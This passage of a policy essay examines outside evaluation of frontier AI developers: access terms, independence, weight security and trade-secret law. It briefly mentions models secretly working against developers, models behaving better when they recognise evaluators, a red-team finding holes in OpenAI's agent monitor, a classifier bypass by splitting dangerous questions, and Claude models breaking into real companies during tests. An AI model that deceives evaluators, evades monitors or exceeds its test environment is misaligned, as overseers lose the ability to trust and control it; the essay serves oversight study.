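Apollo's four claims all concern whether models might secretly work against OpenAI. Two of them are that training did not reward such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within limits agreed with the company. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

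The rules on talking to staff are the clearest shortfall. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Von Arx, only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, that this work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

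Apollo also may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the report's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a company risks legal and reputational harm if it formally confirms a false statement. But interviews are most valuable when there is no written record, and in those cases OpenAI can keep the details out of Apollo's report by refusing to confirm them.

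### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

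The arrangement resembles the one banks use, in which risk managers, internal auditors and external auditors check one another's work. The auditor's task is much narrower than a supervisor's, because an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work and need not ask whether the company should be training the model at all. The auditor also reports to the board, so the public might never learn the result.

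A company could probably satisfy this wording with a short visit from a consulting firm or with a team like METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI has presented its November programme, with the approved list of employees, as fulfilling the accord. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

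### Whether inspectors stay independent

People who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs who had secretly recorded dozens of hours of meetings. Segarra alleged that her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, but the recordings suggested that some supervisors were reluctant to confront Goldman.

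AI evaluators may be more exposed to this than bank supervisors because they have fewer fixed standards to apply. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous often has only a judgement to offer, where an accountant could point to a rule, and a friendly company will usually have a plausible alternative. Wills answers that supervision suits fields where regulators are still learning, but such regulators may also be easier to persuade.

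Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small. Six people at Anthropic is well below the Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 per bank, and METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff in total.

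METR has described some of the effects itself. In its work with four companies in early 2026, its need for good relations influenced how hard it fought redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also avoided drawing attention to comparisons between the companies and let them leave the exercise silently. METR stands by its conclusions. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure also confirms that the pressure exists and has changed what the public reads.

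METR's later work is the best reply to Gyges. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research, which was awkward for Anthropic. METR's accompanying assessment worried people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses. A thoroughly captured evaluator would probably have published none of this, though outsiders cannot tell whether a less friendly one would have gone further.

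Wills has collected remedies from banking and nuclear power. Regulators can move supervisors to another company at least every five years, ask outside bodies to review their work, or appoint someone to argue the opposite case. They can also examine one subject at several companies at once, so that a lax practice at one stands out. This last remedy would probably help most in AI, because a supervisor who had seen how four other developers monitor their agents could not easily accept a fifth's claim that better monitoring was impossible. Private evaluators find such comparisons harder if each company controls what the evaluators may publish.

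Supervisors who hope to join a developer later also have a reason to please it. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and OpenAI's terms for its evaluators also include cooling-off periods. The evidence on how much harm such moves do is mixed. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for private jobs in periods of strict enforcement, which suggests that banks value people who know the rules well rather than mainly rewarding leniency. AI companies can offer much larger pay rises than most employers, so a one-year wait may deter few supervisors from moving, but a much longer ban would discourage many good candidates from becoming supervisors.

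### Access that a company can withdraw

Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and a nuclear operator that shut out its resident inspectors would endanger its licence. A voluntary evaluator's only recourse is to announce that the company has asked it to leave, if its contract allows this. That would embarrass a company that has advertised its openness.

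Publicity works less well when a company narrows access instead of ending it. Each of OpenAI's restrictions has a reasonable explanation, so when its November terms fell short of Altman's pledge, an evaluator had no single refusal to denounce. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring the company to publish the full terms, announce any change in advance and give its reasons.

Only legislation would remove the problem, and Amodei has asked for it. Voluntary schemes are useful in the meantime because they let evaluators learn which kinds of access matter before lawmakers have to specify them. But they could weaken the case for a law if politicians came to believe that the companies had already solved the problem. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded to the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

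### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

When Amodei set out the November plan for legislation, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He was accusing a leading company of wanting rules that would entrench its own position, presumably because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. This differs from the worry about friendly inspectors, which the term can also describe.

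Embedded evaluators alone would be a weak barrier to competition. If a developer paid for ten of them at $1 million each a year, the annual cost would be $10 million, or 0.1% of the $10 billion in AI development spending at which the FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment. A start-up would fall below that threshold and pay nothing. The accord that Sacks praised also asks companies to admit outside evaluators, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the law should require companies to do so.

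Other parts of Amodei's plan are easier to criticise on these grounds. Limits on the pace of development could protect whichever company was ahead when they took effect, although that company would also have to slow down. If a law allowed only a few approved bodies to evaluate developers, and the best qualified had close social ties to Anthropic, its competitors could fairly object to having them on site. The government could meet that objection by assigning the evaluators itself and letting a developer challenge an assignment for a conflict of interest.

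## The security objection

Developers have a security reason to keep out even independent inspectors. Each person with a pass, each account on the company's systems and each copied file gives a thief another route to the model weights. Anyone who stole the weights could use the model without its safeguards, and the developer could not take them back.

A supervisor could add more risk than an ordinary contractor because it oversees several companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that a supervisor with equally good security stores a copy of all five models. Each developer's annual risk would nearly double, to 3.96%, and it could not remove the added risk by spending more on its own security. A thief who broke into the supervisor's systems would get all five models at once. Spies would presumably try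 harder to break in as a result, so the supervisor would need better security than the developers just to keep its own risk at 2%.

Much of this argument depends on the supervisor keeping copies of the weights. If inspectors examine the weights on the developer's servers instead, more people and accounts still have access, but there is no second copy to steal.

The research organisation RAND warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require investment to start at once. AI has since improved rapidly. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary under the same title that counts 38 distinct routes of attack. These routes include less secure copies of sensitive data and suppliers with access to information, and a careless inspection could create both.

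*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, reproduces the original five classes of attacker. The lowest is roughly one person with several days and $1,000. The fourth is about 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations annually. The fifth is about 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion, a scale of effort the most capable states reserve for a handful of top priorities. A supervisor that held several companies' weights could well become one of those priorities. Protection against the top two classes may require help from the national security community, and a government supervisor could probably get that help more easily than a private auditor could.

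### Theft by an insider

An inspector with employee-like access poses much the same risk as an employee. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail an inspector, or get its own candidate a job at the inspecting body. Spying through people, including careless talk by staff, was the most important category of threat according to the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted.

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers nine days later, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer had been near the room about six times in September without authority to use it, and had used a company tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. After finding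 the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera, which allegedly filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The complaint does not explain how the engineer might have planned to use the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

If the allegations are true, a spy can pass a developer's own hiring checks, and keeping inspectors out would not have helped. The recorder could capture only conversation, which interviewers and embedded evaluators also hear every day, so the case is more relevant to research secrets than to weights. We cannot tell from it whether inspectors are more or less likely than staff to steal. Much of the evidence comes from cameras and search records, which is a good reason to keep similar records of inspectors' movements.

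The added risk also depends on how many people already have access. If 500 employees can reach the weights, a supervisory team of 15 raises that number by 3%. Those 15 might be more attractive to a spy than the average employee because they know several companies' secrets. The supervisor could reduce the risk by letting only two of the 15 open the weights.

### Break-ins at the inspector's systems

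In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and personnel. According to Cathedral's draft report, the material they reached included salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said that the agents had never reached source code or weights, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications.

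*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If so, the incident supports part of the objection, because a well-defended company was exposed through a weaker partner. An inspecting body would be another partner, and its files would contain similar transcripts and messages.

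The weights apparently stayed safe because the business software offered no easy route to them. This is encouraging for inspections that leave the weights with the developer, but the evidence is limited. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and a hostile intruder would have had good reason to continue. The incident also suggests that RAND's classes of attacker may be out of date, because RAND defines them by people and money, and a small team with AI agents may now be able to do what once required a large team.

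Neither incident involved a regulator, but regulators have been breached too. In 2025 the OCC, which supervises American national banks, told Congress that intruders had accessed its staff's emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The intruders had reportedly had access since mid-2023. Some large banks responded to the breach by sending the agency less information electronically. A similar breach at an AI supervisor could make even cooperative developers reluctant to share information.

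An outside tester's systems can also endanger other organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes cases where Claude models reached the internet while using third-party test environments and broke into real companies' systems.

### Leaks through reports

An inspection report could help someone defeat a model's safeguards, even though it would not contain the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its classifiers learn which attacks get past them. If a report explains that a classifier misses dangerous questions when the user splits them into five harmless-looking parts, anyone who reads it before the developer fixes the fault can use that method.

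Reports can also reveal research secrets. An evaluator can sometimes work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and one who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Training methods are easy to leak because a few paragraphs can describe them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a rival eight months behind could halve the computing it needs by stealing the right methods.

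The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove details of their cybersecurity and "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public version of a verifier's report, or put them in a confidential annex. It also requires the government to set up a secure way to submit reports. The protections are weaker for reports sent to the states. State attorneys general who opt in would receive redacted copies of the regular reports, but they may also receive the urgent supplements that a verifier writes when it finds a new problem, and the bill's redaction rules do not clearly cover these. If 20 states opted in, a description of an unfixed flaw could be stored on 20 more government networks.

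Developers also lose secrets when no inspectors are involved. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and think there have probably been many more cases that the public does not know about. They warn that a company may protect its public interface well while leaving its training systems or weight storage exposed. An inspector who finds such a weakness makes theft harder, as METR's employee did in a small way by finding holes in Anthropic's monitoring. Inspection could therefore improve security overall, provided that inspectors examine the company's defences and don't take copies of what those defences protect.

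### Disabling the developer's logs

An EU rule could make theft during an inspection harder to detect. Under Article 2(3) of its implementing regulation, the European Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access to a model. This stops the developer from preparing for the tests, or from recognising the evaluators' account and connecting it to a better-behaved version of the model.

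Security teams use access logs to detect intruders. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company says it cut off access the same day. If logging were off for an evaluator's account and a spy stole the password, the developer might not notice. The account could also be one of the most valuable in the company to steal, because it might have unusually deep access to the model.

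The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A log of questions and answers would reveal the test, so the Commission can easily justify disabling it. It would have more trouble justifying disabling a log that records only which account connected, from which device, for how long and how much data left the system. The developer might be able to infer roughly how large the test was from such a log, but not what was in it. The regulation does not distinguish between the two kinds of log, so the Commission should make the distinction in each decision requesting access.

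Even a simple count of outgoing data would catch the crudest kind of theft, without recording the evaluators' questions. Suppose the evaluators collect a million answers of 2,000 bytes each, or 2 gigabytes in total. One terabyte of weights is 500 times as much. An alarm set at 10 gigabytes would allow the evaluators five times the data they need and would stop a thief who had taken 1% of the weights.

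The developer could also keep a full, encrypted log and let the Commission hold the key. After a suspected break-in, investigators could decrypt the log and see what the intruder had done. The log would be less useful during the break-in, because the developer's security team could not read it and the Commission would have to monitor it day and night.

The regulation's rules on outside experts are similarly general. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has, or has access to, information security protocols. The expert must maintain appropriate protocols throughout the appointment, and the Commission may end it if the protection of confidential information becomes inadequate. But the regulation sets no minimum standard and does not require background checks, and dismissing an expert will not recover stolen weights. The Commission could fill part of this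 gap by requiring a particular RAND security level in its calls for experts. The AI Act also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, and the regulation extends this duty to the experts, which should leave little to steal long after an evaluation.

### Security rules for auditors and verifiers

The US FRONTIER Act leaves most security arrangements to the developer, but gives it much more freedom to restrict auditors than to restrict verifiers. Under section 4(c), a large developer may impose security protocols on its annual auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and require all review to take place on its own premises. The section does not require these restrictions to be reasonable, although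 an auditor could object to any that denied it the access the section guarantees.

Section 5(e) allows only "reasonable" protocols for licensed verifiers, and these must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In American constitutional law, a narrowly tailored restriction goes little further than its purpose requires, and a court would probably read the phrase similarly here.

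In the earlier example, a model answered 24 of 200 virus questions and refused 70. The developer could make an auditor read all 200 responses on a screen in a locked room without taking notes. The auditor might notice many refusals but would struggle to count them accurately. A verifier could argue that a complete ban on notes is not narrowly tailored, because requiring notes to be kept on a company laptop that never leaves the room would protect the same secrets. The largest developers must admit both an auditor and a verifier, so the two could read the same file under different rules.

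There are good reasons to restrict verifiers less. They judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, which requires more detailed work than checking compliance, and they would lose their licences for breaking the rules. But it is strange that section 5(e) omits cybersecurity, national security and public safety as grounds for restricting them, since they would have the deepest access at the companies that spies most want to enter. The omission probably would not expose model weights, which are almost certainly protected as trade secrets. It matters more for information such as a correct answer about how to make a virus more contagious, which is dangerous but may have no commercial value. Congress could add the missing grounds and still require narrow tailoring, without hindering verifiers much.

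The bill's five-year retention rule also makes verifiers keep material that an auditor might have to leave behind. A verifier with three clients would gradually build up the kind of collection that makes supervisors a target. Any subcontractors would have the same confidentiality duties, but they would add more networks to secure. The government's regulations could let each developer store a sealed archive on the verifier's behalf, while the verifier keeps only the hashes.

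### What safeguards cost the inspector

The simplest way to protect the weights is to keep them on the developer's machines. Inspectors can send requests through a controlled interface or work on the developer's laptop, but they then do not control their own equipment. They may have to ask the developer to install software, and if the developer's servers fail for a day, they lose a tenth of a ten-day visit. They also cannot repeat a test once the developer has withdrawn the model.

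An isolated room gives further protection. Inspectors leave their phones outside and use computers with no internet connection, and the developer's staff may escort them through the building. These measures make remote theft very difficult and casual copying harder. The isolation also cuts inspectors off from their colleagues, so a virologist who could have answered a question in a five-minute call may have to fly in. Escorts are reasonable in corridors, but they are a problem in staff interviews because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager while another employee is listening.

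Vetting can exclude some people whom a foreign government could bribe or blackmail. Charnock and colleagues also recommend temporary accounts that close automatically, limiting access to what each person's role requires, and dividing duties between people. But government security vetting can take months, and citizenship rules may exclude many of the best candidates in a field that recruits internationally. An inspector with narrow permissions can also examine only part of the evidence. For example, someone who finds a suspicious training log may have to wait for a colleague with the right account to open the checkpoint it mentions.

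Security can also conflict with measures that keep supervisors independent, such as rotation. If teams of 20 rotate between companies after five years, 40 people instead of 20 will have learned each developer's secrets over ten years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of a secret, as the main principle for protecting research methods. But a supervisor who compares how five companies monitor their agents is valuable because they know about all five. One compromise is to have a separate team visit each company and pass only general findings to a small group that compares them, though that group would miss some of the details that make a comparison convincing.

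Secure computing could protect the inspector's questions as well as the developer's weights. The inspector would encrypt the questions and send them to a secure enclave on one of the developer's chips. The developer would load the encrypted weights into the same enclave, which would run the test and release only the score. The Commission would then have much less reason to disable logging, because the developer's logs would contain no readable questions.

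An inspector using an enclave could not explore freely. In the virus example, the 70 refusals would not have shown in the score of 12%, and only someone who read the answers would have known to count them. The inspector would have to suspect the problem first and then write another program to test for it. The developer would also want to check that the inspector's program did not export weights disguised as results, and reading the program could show the developer how the test worked. Charnock and colleagues add that current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

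Limits on outgoing data are much easier to set up. Model weights are very large, while the answers inspectors need are usually small, so a slow connection hinders a thief far more than a tester. One terabyte holds a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, and it contains 8 × 10^12 bits:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

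The table applies the same calculation to other things an inspector might send out. The activations are for a model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token.

| Material | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-page description of a training method | 20 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 0.16 seconds |
| One million short answers | 2 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
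| All activations for one answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

The slower speed would hardly affect an inspector who needs only text. An inspector who studies activations could send out the data for only five or six answers a day, and would have to do most of the analysis on the developer's computers. Working there is usually possible, but the inspector would again depend on the developer for software and computing time.

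A limit like this works only if it covers every way of taking data out. Four connections at 1 megabit per second would cut the 93 days to 23, and so would compressing each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which typically makes the model only slightly worse. A thief could also copy the whole file to a pocket-sized drive, so the limit has to come with a ban on removable storage. Somebody must also watch for theft, since the OCC's intruders reportedly had well over a year, long enough to take a terabyte several times at 1 megabit per second. Even a perfect limit would not stop an inspector from remembering a training method and describing it to a friend. A developer has to rely mainly on vetting and confidentiality law to prevent that.

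## The trade-secret objection

Inspectors may remember what they see, but they can be punished under confidentiality law for passing it on, and so can a rival that uses it. Much of this law protects trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American and EU law use almost the same definition. Under both, a developer keeps its protection when it shares the information with staff, contractors or officials who must keep it confidential. It loses protection if the information becomes generally known, and it has no claim against a rival that discovers the same thing independently.

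### What counts as a secret

Training methods qualify most easily as trade secrets, since a new way of assigning rewards may have taken months of failed experiments to find. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that specific details are easier to claim as secrets than general descriptions, because a competitor can copy the details. A developer with an unusual rule for filtering data could keep the rule secret and still disclose that it filters data. The proportions of code, mathematics, conversation and other material in the training data can also be a secret, even if the web pages in it are public.

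Model weights qualify as trade secrets unless the developer has released them, and plans for new products qualify until the developer announces them. The case is weaker for architecture, the arrangement of a model's layers and parameters, because researchers publish many designs and rivals can sometimes infer parts of one from a model's outputs. Test results are harder to classify. A list of failed training methods could save a rival months, so it has competitive value. A record showing that a model gives useful answers about viruses mainly embarrasses the company, which is not enough to make the record a trade secret.

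Companies may claim more than this. Since January 2026 a Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it, arguing that its datasets and the way it uses them are trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge thought details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but that xAI had described its own too abstractly for its constitutional claim to be likely to succeed. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse the decision on 18 November, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

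### How an inspection could expose a secret

Publication does the most damage, because every competitor gets the information at once and the developer can never make it secret again. If a secret reaches only one competitor, the developer can ask a court to stop that company from using it, and the others still don't know it.

An inspector who later joins a competitor is harder to guard against. After six months inside one developer, an inspector may not need to take any files, because remembering that three of four promising approaches failed may be enough to help the next. The new employer may benefit without knowing that the inspector's guesses draw on a competitor's results. Lawsuits are a poor remedy because the developer has to prove what happened. In June 2026, a judge dismissed a trade-secret suit by xAI against OpenAI over former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret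 Case Against OpenAI* reported that xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

Engineers already move between developers often, so a few inspectors would add little to the total risk of leaks, although one inspector may know several companies' secrets. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. A waiting period before inspectors can work for a developer would therefore be more secure in a statute than in a contract.

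### Article 78 and confidential disclosure in the EU

Margoni and King (2026) describe Article 53 of the EU AI Act, on general-purpose AI models, as a tiered disclosure system. Authorities can obtain technical documentation, businesses that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects, among others, people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

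Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 favours companies. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", and a company can often delay an authority merely by claiming confidentiality. Delay is a fair worry, but Article 78 gives the provider of a general-purpose model no right to refuse. It sets out how authorities must treat secrets, which implies that they will receive some. The Trade Secrets Directive also leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to authorities in the public interest.

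A 2025 judgment that Gauci discusses, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, supports this reading. A credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated decision to the person concerned. The Court of Justice held that such a company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The case was about data protection, but an AI developer would struggle to justify ruling on its own trade-secret claim.

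Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. The European Commission later adopted a version of this for proceedings that may end in a fine. Article 9 of its implementing regulation lets it set a deadline for a company to justify each claim, document by document, and supply redacted copies. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

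### Conflict rules for the EU's outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The draft fixed this period at 12 months, according to PPC Land, so adding "at least" is an improvement.

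A contract in that period does not automatically disqualify anyone. An engineer who left a developer 11 months ago could still evaluate a rival's model if the Commission judged the engineer independent. The 12-month period also covers only past work. Experts must declare their interests, and their duty of professional secrecy outlasts the appointment, but the regulation would let them join a provider the week after their appointment ends. The Commission's own officials, by contrast, must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid any job that conflicts with its interests.

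CCIA Europe (2026) wanted providers to have a formal right to object to an expert, since they may know about ties to competitors or past lawsuits that the Commission does not. The final text lets them submit "reasoned observations". The Commission may then end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a high bar. (The clause also cites the wrong paragraph, which may give lawyers something to argue about.)

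CCIA Europe also objected that one expert could evaluate several competing providers. The final text lists earlier evaluations for the Commission as a factor to consider, but it doesn't forbid repeat work. A ban on repeat work would protect secrets, but it would prevent comparisons between developers and quickly use up the available experts. Separate teams of five for ten providers would need 50 people, more than METR's technical staff.

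Under Article 4, the Commission normally chooses experts through an open call, from a standing list or by procurement, but it may directly appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel. CCIA Europe fears a conflict of interest, because a member could evaluate a model that the panel had warned the Commission about. The Commission could avoid this by not appointing anyone who had backed the warning.

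Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, thinks the conflict-of-interest rules are too weak. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests from the past five years, and both agencies publish the declarations. Uuk would phase in stricter rules for AI, with no restrictions based on past ties until 2 August 2028, because many people with the right skills now work for developers.

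| | Final EU rule | Uuk's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ties in the 12 months before appointment | The Commission considers contracts with any provider | From August 2028, a conflict involving any provider excludes the expert |
| Ties 12 to 36 months before | The Commission may consider them | From August 2028, it considers ties to the provider under evaluation |
| Research funding, free computing and advisory roles | Not mentioned, though some may count as shared "resources" | Covered |
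| Declaration of interests | Required, with no express duty to publish it | Public, covering three years and close family |
| Jobs with providers afterwards | No restriction | None for 12 months |

The measure in the last row would do most to protect trade secrets, because many secrets in this field would be out of date after a year. The measure on free computing could exclude some of the best evaluators, probably including METR unless it found another source of computing.

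### Competitors' secrets in the Commission's file

A case against one developer may depend on another's documents. For example, the Commission might show that a developer's safety tests are poor by comparing them with a competitor's. The accused developer has a right to see the evidence, but the competitor has good reason to keep its documents from a rival.

Article 8 of the implementing regulation therefore divides access to the file. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with the secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, named in advance by the developer, may normally read everything unredacted except the authorities' confidential and internal papers. These advisers may not be employees of the developer or tell it what they have read, and the Commission can require them to read some documents on its premises.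 In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them too.

If one of these outside advisers takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it ends, both the adviser and the developer must promptly tell the Commission the terms. The adviser must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents and will keep the contents secret.

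The adviser only has to give notice and may still take the job. The duty also covers only employment or a similar arrangement. A lawyer at an outside firm who takes on a competitor as a client would probably not have to report it, but could not use anything from the file.

CCIA Europe found these safeguards too weak and wanted access on a need-to-know basis. It also criticised how little time companies have to object when the Commission plans to disclose something they regard as confidential. The final text kept the limit at one week. If a company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information, which gives the company time to ask the EU's courts for an urgent order. A week is short if 500 documents are in dispute, but the company should already have had a reason for marking each one confidential.

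### Secrets given to the American government

In the United States, the Constitution limits what the government may do with secrets it has obtained. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell its pesticides. The law let the agency publish some of this data and use it when judging competitors' products.

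The Court's answer depended on what protection the law gave the data when Monsanto submitted it. Until October 1972 the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. From then until the end of September 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee would be a "taking", for which the government must pay. After that, under a new law, companies had notice that the agency might disclose or use their data, and Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell.

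Congress can therefore decide how much secrecy to offer AI developers, as long as it announces the terms in advance. This power has limits. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the companies could have avoided the law by not selling there. Hattingh explains that courts weigh the economic damage, the public purpose and the company's reasonable expectations, and suggests that disclosure to regulators alone might meet part of the public's need. A law that required developers to publish their training methods would be much easier to challenge than one that let inspectors read them in confidence.

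The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. Companies cannot sue under the act, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information unlawfully. The act generally does not cover private verifiers, and its wording leaves it unclear whether it covers former federal employees. Other federal laws cover both groups. They punish trade-secret theft with up to ten years in prison and allow the owner to sue.

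Journalists and competitors can also request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had requested data on how much individual shops received in food stamps. Lower courts had allowed agencies to withhold commercial information as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

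Suppose a developer gives a federal supervisor a ten-page description of a new training method, under a statute that requires secrecy. An official who emailed the description to a friend at another company would commit a crime, and the developer could sue that company if it knowingly used the method. If a journalist requested the description, the supervisor could refuse to release it.

The outcome is less clear if the supervisor tells other developers to adopt the method because it makes models more honest. Under *Monsanto*, using a secret for a competitor's benefit can be a taking, just as publishing it can. Supervisors who spread good safety practices as Wills proposes would have to keep to general advice, such as "test for this earlier in training", or get the owner's permission to share more.

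If Congress later ordered the supervisor to publish the description, the developer would probably receive compensation but could not normally block publication. The amount would be hard to set because the developer could keep using the method and would lose only its lead over competitors, who might have found the method themselves within months. The earlier promise of confidentiality would not cover any method the developer handed over after the change.

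### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

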